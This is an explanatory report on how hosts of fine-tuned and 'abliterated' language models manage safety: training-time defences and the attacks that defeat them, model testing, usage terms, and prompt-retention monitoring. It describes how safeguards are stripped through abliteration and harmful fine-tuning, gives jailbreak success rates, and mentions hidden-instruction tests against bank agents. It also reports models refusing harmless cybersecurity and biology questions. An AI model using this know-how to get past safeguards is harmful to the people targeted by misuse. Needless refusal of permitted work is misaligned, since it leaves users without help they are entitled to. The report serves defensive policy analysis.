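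*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that acts only during the customer's training. A language model contains many attention heads, components that set how strongly each token draws on the others. Many heads put much of their attention on one token, often the first, even though it carries little meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. Liu and colleagues measured the strength of the sink in each head when the model processes harmful answers and when it processes refusals. As they trained models on more harmful data, more heads had a stronger sink on harmful answers than on refusals.

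The host keeps its own small stock of harmful answers and refusals, and at every training step it:

1. calculates the ordinary loss on a batch of the customer's data;
2. measures the difference, d, for every head on a batch from its own stock;
3. adds a penalty, λ × the average of max(0, d), to the loss;
4. updates the weights to reduce the total.

The number λ sets the penalty's strength, and 300 worked best. Heads with a negative difference receive no penalty. On Llama-3-8B, with 1,000 examples and p = 0.1, the harmful rate fell from 27.6% to 8.9% and maths accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.5%. Training took about three minutes longer than the usual eleven. Liu and colleagues argue that the heads with a positive difference cause the harmful behaviour, because switching them off reduces it, though they report the opposite effect in one sentence of their paper. The defence could work even if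 that explanation is wrong.

The host applies VaccineBooster once, only before customers train the model, so every customer starts from the same protected model. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) built it from two older defences, Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal calculations in the direction that most weakens its refusals, and trains it to refuse anyway. Booster simulates a harmful training step, much as Antibody does, and pushes the weights towards values where such a step has little effect. The host adds the two corrections together in a single update.

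Akram and colleagues then trained the protected model on 500 harmful examples and nothing else (p = 1). VaccineBooster's answers got the best score from OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.315 (lower is safer), compared with 0.401 for Booster alone. But VaccineBooster refused only 20% of harmful requests, while Booster alone refused 50%.

This is very weak evidence. Akram and colleagues ran each method once on ten test prompts and did not test an undefended model. The gap in refusals is three prompts, which is not statistically significant, and a repeat run of VaccineBooster refused 40%. The firmest finding is that all the versions refused every prompt before the attack and at most half afterwards.

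The table gives the main results for Antibody and Surgery. In the general instructions row, the last two columns give answer quality scores instead of accuracy.

| Test | Harmful rate, undefended | Harmful rate, defended | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody, maths, p = 0.2 | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| Antibody, general instructions, p = 0.2 | 39.5% | 24.2% | 61.4% | 58.1% |
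| Surgery, maths, p = 0.1 | 27.6% | 8.9% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Surgery, maths, no harmful data | 15.1% | 5.5% | 67.2% | 69.4% |
| Surgery, maths, p = 0.1, learning rate ten times higher | 43.2% | 23.3% | 8.7% | 6.2% |

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. At ten times the usual rate, Surgery lost much of its effect, but the model also became nearly useless at maths. A customer who wanted a capable model would therefore gain little by raising the rate that far.

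Filtering the training data first leaves these defences with less to counteract. Suppose a file contains 200 harmful examples and 800 harmless ones (p = 0.2), and a filter removes 90% of the harmful ones. The remaining 20 make up about 2.4% of the filtered file (p = 0.024). In Nguyen and colleagues' undefended runs, the harmful rate was 2.1% with no harmful examples, 10.7% at p = 0.05 and 23.9% at p = 0.2. The filter alone would therefore probably reduce the rate from 23.9% to between 2.1% and 10.7%.

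### Attacks on these defences

Two papers from May 2026 tested defences of this kind against an attacker who has the weights. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined TAR and SEAM, two methods meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model's safeguards away. They used two simple, well-known attacks that involve no training, including abliteration. Before the attacks, the protected models answered fewer than 10% of harmful requests in most tests. Under attack, they answered between 16% and 96%.

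The top of that range overstates the attack's success, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 edited versions of the model answered it. By that count, the attack raised the share of requests answered on one benchmark from 2% to 73% for a Llama model protected by SEAM. With a single version chosen in advance, the share was 58%, so SEAM still clearly failed. When TAR protected the same model, the share rose only from 5% to 6% with a single version. But TAR had damaged the model, which scored 47.4% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 68.0% without the protection.

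In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences hold up if the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences, including Vaccine and Booster, to four open-weight models and trained each protected model on three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. The protected model became more harmful in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the protected models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model finished at 0.528.

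One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But that model was already much less capable than the original before the attacks, scoring 0.425 on general tests against 0.664. In some other runs the model became harmful but lost much of its ability, which is a partial success for the defence. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, but the pattern across 72 runs is unlikely to be due to chance.

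A host that trains the model itself, keeps the weights and serves the result only through its API is in a better position, because its customers can't edit the weights to abliterate the model. Kuo and colleagues say that attackers with open weights can combine and search through attacks in ways that an API does not allow. But their results apply fully to a platform that lets customers download the models they have trained, and to any host that accepts weights modified elsewhere.

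The results on continued training apply partly to a host. Zloczower and colleagues' attacker used only harmful data and chose the learning rate and the length of training. A host can reject such a file, limit passes through the data and fix the learning rate. If it leaves those settings to customers and relies on a base model that it protected in advance, its situation is quite close to that of the 72 runs.

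Antibody's weighting of examples and Surgery's penalty both act during training, so they work only if the host runs the training. Zloczower and colleagues, who surveyed fifteen defences, set Antibody's weighting aside for this reason and did not test Antibody or Surgery. In their own tests of Antibody, Nguyen and colleagues found that the harmful rate stayed below 10% after 100 passes through the training data but rose sharply at ten times the usual learning rate. The defence therefore also depends on limiting training settings such as the learning rate.

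A host's control over training protects a model only if the host uses that control. In 2023, OpenAI ran the training and let customers choose only the number of passes over the data, yet ten examples were enough to strip the model's safeguards. Newer defences look much better, but their developers tested them on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using harmful examples much like those the host already held. Nobody has shown that these defences work on a model the size of Kimi K3, or against a customer who knows which defence the host uses and writes training data to evade it.

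### Testing the finished model

To test a finished model, the host sends it a fixed set of harmful requests and compares its answers with those of the original model. This can catch damage that nobody could have seen in the fine-tuning data, so it is the best check for accidents like the one with Alpaca. It is also the only technical check available to a host that receives finished weights.

A host that tests the original model under one system prompt (the standing instructions placed before each conversation) and the tuned model under another could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of training. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the untouched GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmful rate of 0%, 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5%, depending on the system prompt. Ideally, the host would test both models under the prompt that the customer plans to use.

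An average over all requests can also hide the damage. In Qi and colleagues' tests, harmless fine-tuning weakened models' safeguards unevenly, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories. A host that tests mainly for bomb-making and child abuse could approve a model that now writes phishing emails.

A screening test also needs enough prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 330 requests, its true rate of harmful answers to requests of that kind is below 0.9% with 95% confidence. With only ten requests, the same result would leave open a rate as high as 26%. A ten-prompt test can spot a model with no safeguards left, but it is too small to reliably find the partial losses that fine-tuning on harmless data tends to cause.

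It makes sense for hosts to record refusals and harmful content separately, because Akram and colleagues' results show that a model can refuse less often and still produce milder content when it answers. Their keyword-based harm score was sometimes misleading, since a well-written refusal mentions the dangerous thing it refuses and so can score as more harmful than a compliant answer. It therefore makes sense to have a capable model do the grading. Hosts should also test the model's ordinary ability, since a model that answers everything with nonsense poses little danger.

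Even a large, careful test reveals only the behaviour it triggers. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a harmful rate of 4.2% on the standard test, close enough to the original's 1.8% that a host might well have approved it. The rate was 63.3% under conditions that a tester would have had no reason to try. A bad result is therefore good evidence that a model is unsafe, but a good result is much weaker evidence of safety if the customer wanted to deceive the host, though it is far more reassuring if the customer is honest.

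### Releasing, restricting or refusing

Qi and colleagues advise against releasing a model that fails its safety test, but they don't say how bad a result counts as failing. A fixed limit would be hard to defend because the original models differ so much. It is more sensible to compare the tuned model with its own original. If the rate of harmful responses has changed little in every category, the host can release the model.

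If a model's rate of harmful responses has risen after training on data that looks innocent, the cause is most likely an accident, and the host can offer to retrain the model. A lower learning rate may help. Adding examples of refusals to the customer's data may also help, but only up to a point. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised its harmful rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 refusals into the Alpaca data, the rate was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%. When the training data contained 100 openly harmful examples instead, adding 100 refusals lowered the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%.

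The host can also try to repair the finished weights. Nguyen and colleagues describe several methods, including Safe LoRA, which removes the parts of an adapter's changes that point away from safe behaviour, and Antidote, which finds and deletes the weights most responsible for harmful answers. These methods don't need the customer's data, so in principle a host could use them on imported weights too. The host would then have to test the model again for both ability and safety.

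Restricting a model makes sense when the customer has a good use for it but the safeguards have not fully recovered. The host can refuse downloads, serve the model only to the customer who trained it, and put classifiers on the live traffic. Given 1,000 harmful requests, the original Llama-2 would give harmful answers to about 3, and the version trained on Alpaca to about 161. A classifier that stopped 90% of those 161 answers would let about 16 through, roughly five times as many as the original model would give without a classifier. Whether that is acceptable depends on who can reach the model. It probably is for an internal tool used by twenty accountants, but a public chatbot would need more work first.

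Refusing to serve the model is the right response when the fine-tuning data is openly harmful, or when the safeguards have collapsed and the customer can't explain why. Refusing works best when the host holds the only copy of the model.

Refusal tests don't suit a host that sells stripped models, because these models fail them by design. The host can still test a model's capabilities and decline to offer one that gives real help with, for example, biological weapons. A less capable stripped model may pass that test and still write phishing emails for anyone who asks, so the host has to control such misuse through its terms of service and monitoring.

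## Usage terms and the choice to host stripped models

Several contracts usually apply to a single request, and the host's terms are only one of them. Suppose a customer uses a router to send a prompt to a stripped copy of GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai's licence binds the host that runs the weights. The host's acceptable use policy binds the router, which is the host's account holder. The router's terms bind the customer, and the customer's own terms bind the people who use its product. Each contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, so a prohibition in the licence binds the end user only if every company in between includes it in its own terms.

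### When the licence has no use restrictions

Z.ai's licence contains almost no usage terms for the other companies to pass on. According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian consultancy noze, it follows the MIT licence (a short, permissive standard text) almost word for word, so anyone may use, modify and sell the model. Z.ai added one condition. Companies that sell access to the model and have group revenue above $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months must pass a security review before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that only relay requests to other hosts, such as routers, are exempt.

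The condition depends on the host's size, not on what its customers do. Under the licence, a startup may remove GLM-5.3's safeguards and sell access to anyone, while Amazon would need to pass Z.ai's review even to serve the original model to hospitals. Z.ai also has no contractual way to stop a host whose customers use the model for crime. The only remaining limits are the law and the terms set by the host, the router and the customer.

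Z.ai did briefly control access to the model by withholding its weights because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It announced the model in mid-August 2026, promised the weights within about two weeks, and published them on August 25, three days early.

Other developers attach rules to the weights themselves. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) applies even to people who run its models on their own machines. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi developer, prohibited anyone from hosting Falcon 180B through an API. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the weights the company makes available and "any modified version" of them. The policy also makes anyone who lets others use the weights through a product responsible for those users' compliance, so a host that served a stripped copy would be answerable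 to Thinking Machines for what its customers did.

Such rules are hard to enforce because the developer never sees the traffic. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a Stanford study, Klyman noted that nobody had yet tested whether one well-known family of licences with use restrictions could legally be enforced, and that few people would be paid to enforce them.

Large cloud providers that host developers' models pass the developers' terms on to customers. Under AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, for example, customers who use Anthropic's models may not train competing models with them, or resell the service without Anthropic's approval. Customers who import weights are responsible for complying with the licence, and if it has no use restrictions, only the cloud provider's own terms and the law limit how they use the model.

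The Hugging Face hub carries thousands of abliterated models. Uploaders can restrict downloads through gated access, which requires users to apply before they can get the files. A demonstration page, Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, shows how the feature could handle applications to Z.ai's programme for security partners, with someone reviewing each request by hand. The hub's entry for the original model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), is not gated.

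Routers can be stricter or looser than the hosts behind them. One small router prohibits pornographic, violent and political content in its *Terms of Service and Content Review*, and may freeze the accounts of users who often trigger its content review. AllModels advertises its *Abliterated Model Router* as a single address for stripped models. Several hosts serve a stripped GLM-5.3 there under one name, and the router can fall back from one to another. If one host withdraws the model or tightens its rules, the customer's next request can go to a competitor, so the service may continue without interruption.

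### What the policies forbid

Hosts' and developers' policies differ most in their wording on hacking and the removal of safeguards. The table compares four documents, the first two of which are from Thinking Machines, the company behind Tinker.

| Document | Hacking | Removing safeguards | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, service terms | No transmitting of viruses or "other malicious code" | No bypassing of measures that restrict access to the service | The company may monitor use and may suspend customers immediately |
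| Thinking Machines, model policy | No creating of "cyberweapons or malicious code" | No removing of measures in the weights, at least for prohibited ends | An address for reporting incidents |
| CloudSigma | No tools designed to compromise systems "without authorisation" | No circumventing of safety measures in models or the platform | Immediate suspension or termination |
| Abliteration.ai, page for security teams | Only with "explicit written authorization" for the target | No rule, since the product is a stripped model | The company says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts |

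CloudSigma's *Acceptable Use Policy* makes an exception for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weak points. Thinking Machines' model policy has no such exception, so a tester who writes an exploit for a paying client could be violating it. Klyman describes this as a common problem. Other researchers had found that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from their policies, and more than 350 people signed an open letter asking for one.

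The model policy's clause on safeguards is also unclear. Users may not "circumvent, disable, or remove measures implemented in the Model Materials". The clause then lists other acts and ends with "to engage in conduct or generate or manipulate content prohibited by this Model AUP". If that ending applies to the whole clause, a company may strip a model to produce training data for a hate speech filter, provided nothing else in the policy prohibits it. If the ending applies only to the later acts, stripping a model is a breach whatever the purpose. A host that wants to ban stripped models, or allow them for some purposes, would do better to say so in a separate sentence.

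Thinking Machines' service terms predate the model policy and contain no rule about a model's refusals. The closest clause covers measures that restrict access to the service, such as account limits. If the two documents conflict over the use of the weights, the model policy prevails. A customer who fine-tunes another developer's model on the platform must also follow that developer's terms, to which Thinking Machines is not a party.

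Customers bear most of the responsibility under these terms. Thinking Machines Lab makes them solely responsible for activity on their users' accounts and for the data they upload, and requires them to cover the company's costs if their use leads to a claim. Some prohibitions are broad. Customers may not upload health or financial information, which would rule out much of the fine-tuning a hospital or bank might want to do, and they may not use the service in any way the company considers "objectionable". Such vague wording lets a host act against abuse that nobody foresaw, but it also leaves honest customers unsure what is allowed.

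Thinking Machines' terms give it the right, but not the duty, to monitor prompts, outputs and training data through automated and manual review. A company has good reason to write the clause this way, because it can then investigate a suspicious account without having promised to catch the next one. But the clause is evidence only that the company may review this material, since a host that has never read a flagged prompt could use the same wording.

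Developers have disclosed their usage rules more often than how they enforce them. Klyman reports figures from the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers. All ten disclosed which uses they permitted, restricted or prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced these rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Klyman also compared the policies of 30 developers, which ranged in length from Falcon 180B's bans on harming minors, spreading disinformation and harassing people to more than 45 separate prohibitions at Stability AI.

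These figures are old and describe developers rather than independent hosts, but they still show why a long list of prohibited uses is poor evidence that a service is safe. Klyman does think rules can discourage misuse without enforcement, because most users are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy. That is plausible for a marketing firm unsure whether it may imitate a politician's voice, but much less so for someone looking for a model that will write ransomware.

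### Abliteration.ai and GLM-5.3

Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California, shows how little stands in the way of a host that wants to sell a stripped model. On August 31, 2026, six days after Z.ai published the weights, the company launched a hosted version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals under the name abliterated-model-large-v2. As Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company advertised it for "the offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing work other models refuse to do". (Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

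Abliteration.ai's customers can't download the modified weights. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes the business as mainly hosting, with extra features for companies. It adds that nobody can independently verify the company's claim to have done the abliteration itself, and that other stripped versions of GLM-5.3 were already public. Abliteration.ai was also not the first company to sell access to such models.

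The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists its intended customers, including security teams, machine learning researchers, defence and government contractors, and the trust and safety teams that keep abusive material off online platforms. The company says some of the strongest early demand has come from testing the kind of AI agents that banks and other large firms use. For example, a tester might hide instructions in a document to see whether a bank's agent follows them and makes an unapproved payment.

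A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models will not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. Nearly everything else is up to the customer. The company's documentation, *What is abliteration*, states that "Governance is opt-in." Customers can pay separately for Policy Gateway, a product that checks each request against rules they have written. It then allows the request, refuses it, rewrites it, removes sensitive details or passes it to someone for review.

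The company's *LLMs for Security Teams* gives a sample set of rules for a firm that tests its clients' defences. Staff may ask for exploits and vulnerability analysis. The gateway removes personal data and leaked passwords. It escalates requests for fake messages meant to trick employees and for anything outside the work the client has agreed to. Each employee may use two million tokens a day, and the firm can export a log of the gateway's decisions to its own security systems.

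These controls look useful for a company that wants to supervise its own staff. They do nothing to protect outsiders from the customer, because the customer decides whether to have rules and what they are. A fraudster has no reason to buy the gateway, though a security firm worried about its reputation may well do so.

The company has also used a compulsory filter for part of its traffic. In May 2026, its *LLM image moderation API* (2026) described sending every image attached to a request, along with the accompanying text, to a classifier run by OpenAI. The company rejected the whole request if the classifier flagged anything in categories such as violence, hate or sexual content, and customers of the standard service could not turn the check off. The document also listed further protections that the company had yet to build. A host can evidently run an "unrestricted" model behind a filter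 it controls, so leaving most text unfiltered is a commercial choice.

Abliteration.ai requires no standard identity check, and for regular use it stores no prompts or responses. Its terms require customers doing security work to have written authorisation from the owner of any system they test, but they can start without showing it to anyone.

#### The company's defence

When the company's creator introduced the service on Product Hunt, a site where startups announce new products, he complained that refusals were unpredictable and that the same request got different results across models and after small changes in wording. This is a problem for automated work. If a task takes 50 steps and the model has an independent 2% chance of refusing at each one, the task finishes without a refusal only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

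SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* quotes the company's co-founder, identified only as Devon, as saying that defenders should be able to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what bad actors do. Users of mainstream models have also complained about refusals. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers said that the model refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology.

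The case is probably strongest for work that requires offensive text. *AI for trust and safety teams training toxic content classifiers*, another of the company's pages, notes that these teams need toxic examples to train and test their filters. An ordinary model may refuse to write them, and using real messages would mean collecting abuse aimed at real people.

It is weaker for hacking, because ordinary open models seem to refuse little of that work anyway, judging by Zabihi and Pelaseyed's tests. SC Media reports that some security companies value stripped models for advanced red teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones.

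The company argues that identity checks are bad at separating legitimate use from abuse, and warns that barriers to access could shut out smaller providers. SC Media, however, reports that the company has "not yet" put robust checks in place, which suggests that it may do so later. None of the customers named on the company's home page obviously needs to be anonymous. A bank that tests its own agents could easily identify itself, so the defence supports selling stripped models to security teams much better than it supports selling them to anyone with an email address.

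#### The critics' objections

Wright calls removing all safeguards a reckless response to excessive refusals. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" that would create a grey market in stripped copies of mainstream models. AllModels' page suggests that such a market now exists, though Abliteration.ai can't have started it if other companies were selling stripped models first.

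Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them to do harm. The prediction is reasonable, given how readily stripped models comply, but the comparison is less accurate. *ToolAlignBench* found that abliteration made only some models more likely to leak or tamper with data, so a model can lose its tendency to refuse without losing every restraint.

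Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, objects mainly that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation, which he finds "alarming". Wright notes that the testing framework the Trump administration introduced in August is voluntary and exempts open-source models, and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. A rule for American hosts would apply to Abliteration.ai, but not to a host abroad or somebody who downloads the weights.

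The danger the service adds depends partly on how well the original model resists misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. For an attacker who knows those techniques, abliteration can therefore raise compliance by at most 36 percentage points. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But their result also weakens one criticism of Abliteration.ai, because it means much of the danger came with the original weights.

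The hosting itself matters more, because it spares Abliteration.ai's customers the expense of renting a server and the work of setting one up. At one byte each, GLM-5.3's roughly 753 billion weights would in practice need a server with eight H200 chips, or about $24 an hour at the rental price assumed for Kimi K3. Smaller, compressed copies exist, but even those need more than an ordinary laptop.

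Neither the defence nor the objections are based on data about how customers use the service, and a company that does not store prompts would struggle to collect such data.

### A host's four options

A host can refuse stripped models, offer them only to verified customers, put outside classifiers around them or serve them openly. It can also combine restrictions, for example by requiring both verification and a classifier.

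Refusing to host stripped models is the cheapest policy to run, and it ends the host's own contribution to the problem. But the host has to define "stripped", and the obvious definitions fail. Multiverse Computing (2026), a company that compresses AI models, released altered versions of GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B that it says answer fully on censored topics but still refuse harmful requests. A ban on any model with "restrictions removed" would exclude these, although a journalist might have good reason to use one. If the host instead banned only models labelled "abliterated" or "uncensored", it would miss any that the uploader had renamed.

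A host does better to test how each model responds to harmful requests, as it would after fine-tuning, and apply the same limit to all of them. Some original models may then fail too. A host that bans stripped copies of GLM-5.3 but serves the original with no other protection mainly inconveniences people who don't know how to get around the original's refusals. These may well be the careless and impulsive users whom hosting helps most, so the ban still has some value. But it also sends honest testers elsewhere, possibly to a host that doesn't supervise its users.

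**Admitting verified customers.** Defenders can still benefit when access is restricted. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build sophisticated exploits by itself, only to selected organisations, and says they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If a customer turns out to be lying, a host can withdraw access, whereas a hub with gated downloads can't get the file back.

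Verification is slow, though. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each application, 1,000 applications take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person. Independent researchers and small firms will probably find it hardest to prove who they are. Checking a customer only when it opens an account also doesn't help if someone later steals its API key, if it resells its access, or if a router hides the end user from the host.

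A host can add a classifier that blocks some subjects and leaves others open, so a security service could allow exploit code while blocking instructions for making weapons. The host need not build its own classifier. OpenAI offers a free one and suggests using its results to filter content, send requests for review or act against accounts. OpenAI also tells users never to send the tool suspected child sexual abuse material, so a host needs a separate way to detect that.

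A host's classifier would have to block two thirds of uncensored models' harmful answers just to bring them level with ordinary models that have no classifier, going by the compliance rates that Lin and colleagues measured. General-purpose classifiers may block far fewer, as OpenAI's did in Qi and colleagues' 2023 tests, though OpenAI has since released newer versions. Hacking requests are especially hard to filter because an attacker and an authorised tester can send the same words, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker also blocks the customers for whom the host offers the model. A host that uses another company's classifier also has to share its customers' prompts with that company, and some customers will have promised their own clients to keep those prompts private.

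A host can serve stripped models openly, choosing not to know who its customers are or what they ask. This treats a student and a defence contractor alike, and avoids collecting identity documents that a thief could steal. Defenders of open service can fairly say that the weights are already public. Abliteration.ai comes close to this option, but has a few fixed prohibitions. The weakness is that the host must rely on its terms to prevent most misuse. Terms can lead an honest tester to get written permission first, but they are very unlikely to stop a teenager who wants to attack a school's network and has found a model that will explain how.

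Whether a company should host a stripped model depends heavily on the model's size and ability. Refusing to host one that runs on a laptop prevents little misuse, because hosting adds little to what users can already do. Offering unrestricted access is much harder to justify for a model like GLM-5.3, which needs a server and can build working exploits. Abliteration.ai could verify users and run a classifier for a few clearly prohibited subjects while still serving nearly all the customers it says it wants.

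## How long a host keeps prompts and outputs

A host needs some record of what its customers did to enforce its terms, but many customers would rather it kept none. Those with duties of confidentiality often ask for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the host does not keep prompts or outputs after answering, apart from stated exceptions. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an essay by the American AI consultancy Convective, describes ZDR as one name for several promises, each with its own conditions. The value of each promise depends on which records it covers.

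### Four kinds of record

Suppose a fraudster uses a hosted model on March 1 to write an email impersonating a bank, and the bank sends the host a copy on March 20. The host's next step depends on which records it still has.

With the full text of prompts and outputs, the host can search for the wording of a suspected scam email and find the account that produced it. It can then read the surrounding requests to see whether the customer was a fraudster or a company teaching its staff to spot fraud. Full text also lets the host recheck past traffic after learning something new, for example by running an improved classifier over the previous month's requests and outputs.

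Classifier results are much smaller than the prompts and outputs. A typical one might record that a certain account sent a request at 9:14 with a fraud score of 0.91. A host that keeps only these results can count the flags and notice an account that collects 40 in a week. But it can't match a score to the bank's email or check a customer's claim that the flags were mistakes. If the classifier missed the email on March 1, a better one can't find it later because the text is gone. The results can also be sensitive, as with a self-harm flag on a named person's account.

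Account and billing data show who paid, when they sent requests and how long the requests were. The data can help identify a suspect but reveal very little about what the suspect asked for. An account that sends 3,000 requests overnight, each about 400 tokens long, could be writing scams or product descriptions.

Finally, a host may keep selected text for an investigation past its normal deletion date because a classifier flagged it or a court demanded it. This preserves the best evidence available while still letting the host delete everyone else's text. But the host has to select the text before deleting it. If nothing flagged the email and the host deletes unflagged text after a week, the email is deleted 12 days before the bank complains.

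By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs that may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. It deletes them within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them longer or it reasonably needs them to protect its services or a third party from harm. Under those terms, the fraudster's text would still exist on March 20 but probably not on April 5.

### What "zero" retention leaves in place

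OpenAI lets approved customers keep their text out of these logs through either of two options. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes the text from the logs and leaves the rest of the service unchanged. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also removes the text, and it overrides any request to store a response for later use. Customers who choose either option become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies.

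Neither removes account data, such as user profiles, usage statistics and billing information, which OpenAI calls "system data". Some features also require storage. OpenAI keeps uploaded files, saved conversations and fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, so a customer with ZDR who fine-tunes a model still leaves a record of it. To avoid repeating work, OpenAI may also keep an encrypted intermediate form of a prompt on its processors for up to 24 hours. If the model calls an outside service, that service keeps data under its own policy. Anthropic has similar exceptions, and its ZDR agreements don't normally cover products still in beta.

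Under zero data retention (ZDR), a host can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives and block the harmful ones, but it can't review the text afterwards.

Child sexual abuse material is a separate exception to Zero Data Retention (ZDR). Even under ZDR, OpenAI scans incoming images and files for this material and keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can review it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains in a footnote that the law requires the company to report apparent material of this kind. The exception covers images but not written prompts. A duty to report does little on its own to uncover abuse, since a host that never scans will rarely find anything to report.

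OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer on particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI calls this Safety Retention and promises written notice in advance. The notice gives honest customers time to move confidential work elsewhere, but it also warns customers who are misusing the models.

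### The dispute over retention in 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards. Anthropic classed both as "Covered Models", its term for models capable enough to need special treatment, and required all prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Consumer accounts already had a retention period, so the change affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR).

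Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one works, and a spying or extortion campaign may consist of steps that look harmless individually.

The research firm Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode companies' existing ZDR agreements, with no way to opt out. A company could keep ZDR only by staying with older Claude models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the new models. Forrester also noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility"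 were now closely related. This inference is weak because the order concerns access to models before release, not customers' prompts.

OpenAI responded on August 19 with a preview of Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI presented it as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR), and said that other recent models had forced customers to accept retention. But it conceded Anthropic's main technical point, that checks under ordinary ZDR examine each interaction alone and can miss a pattern across several. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together look like an attempted cyberattack.

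Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed someone had to keep prompts and outputs but disagreed about who. He was speaking in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade press. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer.

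Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's position within two weeks. On September 1 it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the monitored text in their own cloud accounts. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, many of them banks and other regulated firms. EFS was not ready, so Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime.

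Willing's headline overstates this as the end of the retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's policy as it stood in late November, 30-day retention is still the default minimum for all six covered models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which joined the list on November 9. The temporary ZDR option covers the three Fable models but none of the Mythos models. It is for eligible customers' internal business applications, though some products built on Claude may extend it to their own business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the option, including in response to misuse, and the company's live classifiers and enforcement still apply while it is in use.

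Data is also retained under EFS, but in the customer's storage instead of Anthropic's. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

### Who holds the text and who receives a flag

With all of its options switched on, EFS works like this:

1. The customer sends a request to Claude, and live classifiers check it as they would any other.
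2. The prompt and the response go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with keys the customer controls. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
3. An automated system reads a moving window of the stored text. It looks for signs of serious misuse across sessions and accounts, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or use of a stolen password or API key.
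4. If it finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the alert from storage or through an API.
5. The team looks up the original text in its own records and decides what to do.

The customer's encryption keys protect the text from thieves and curious employees at Anthropic, but not from the automated system, which has to read the text to detect misuse.

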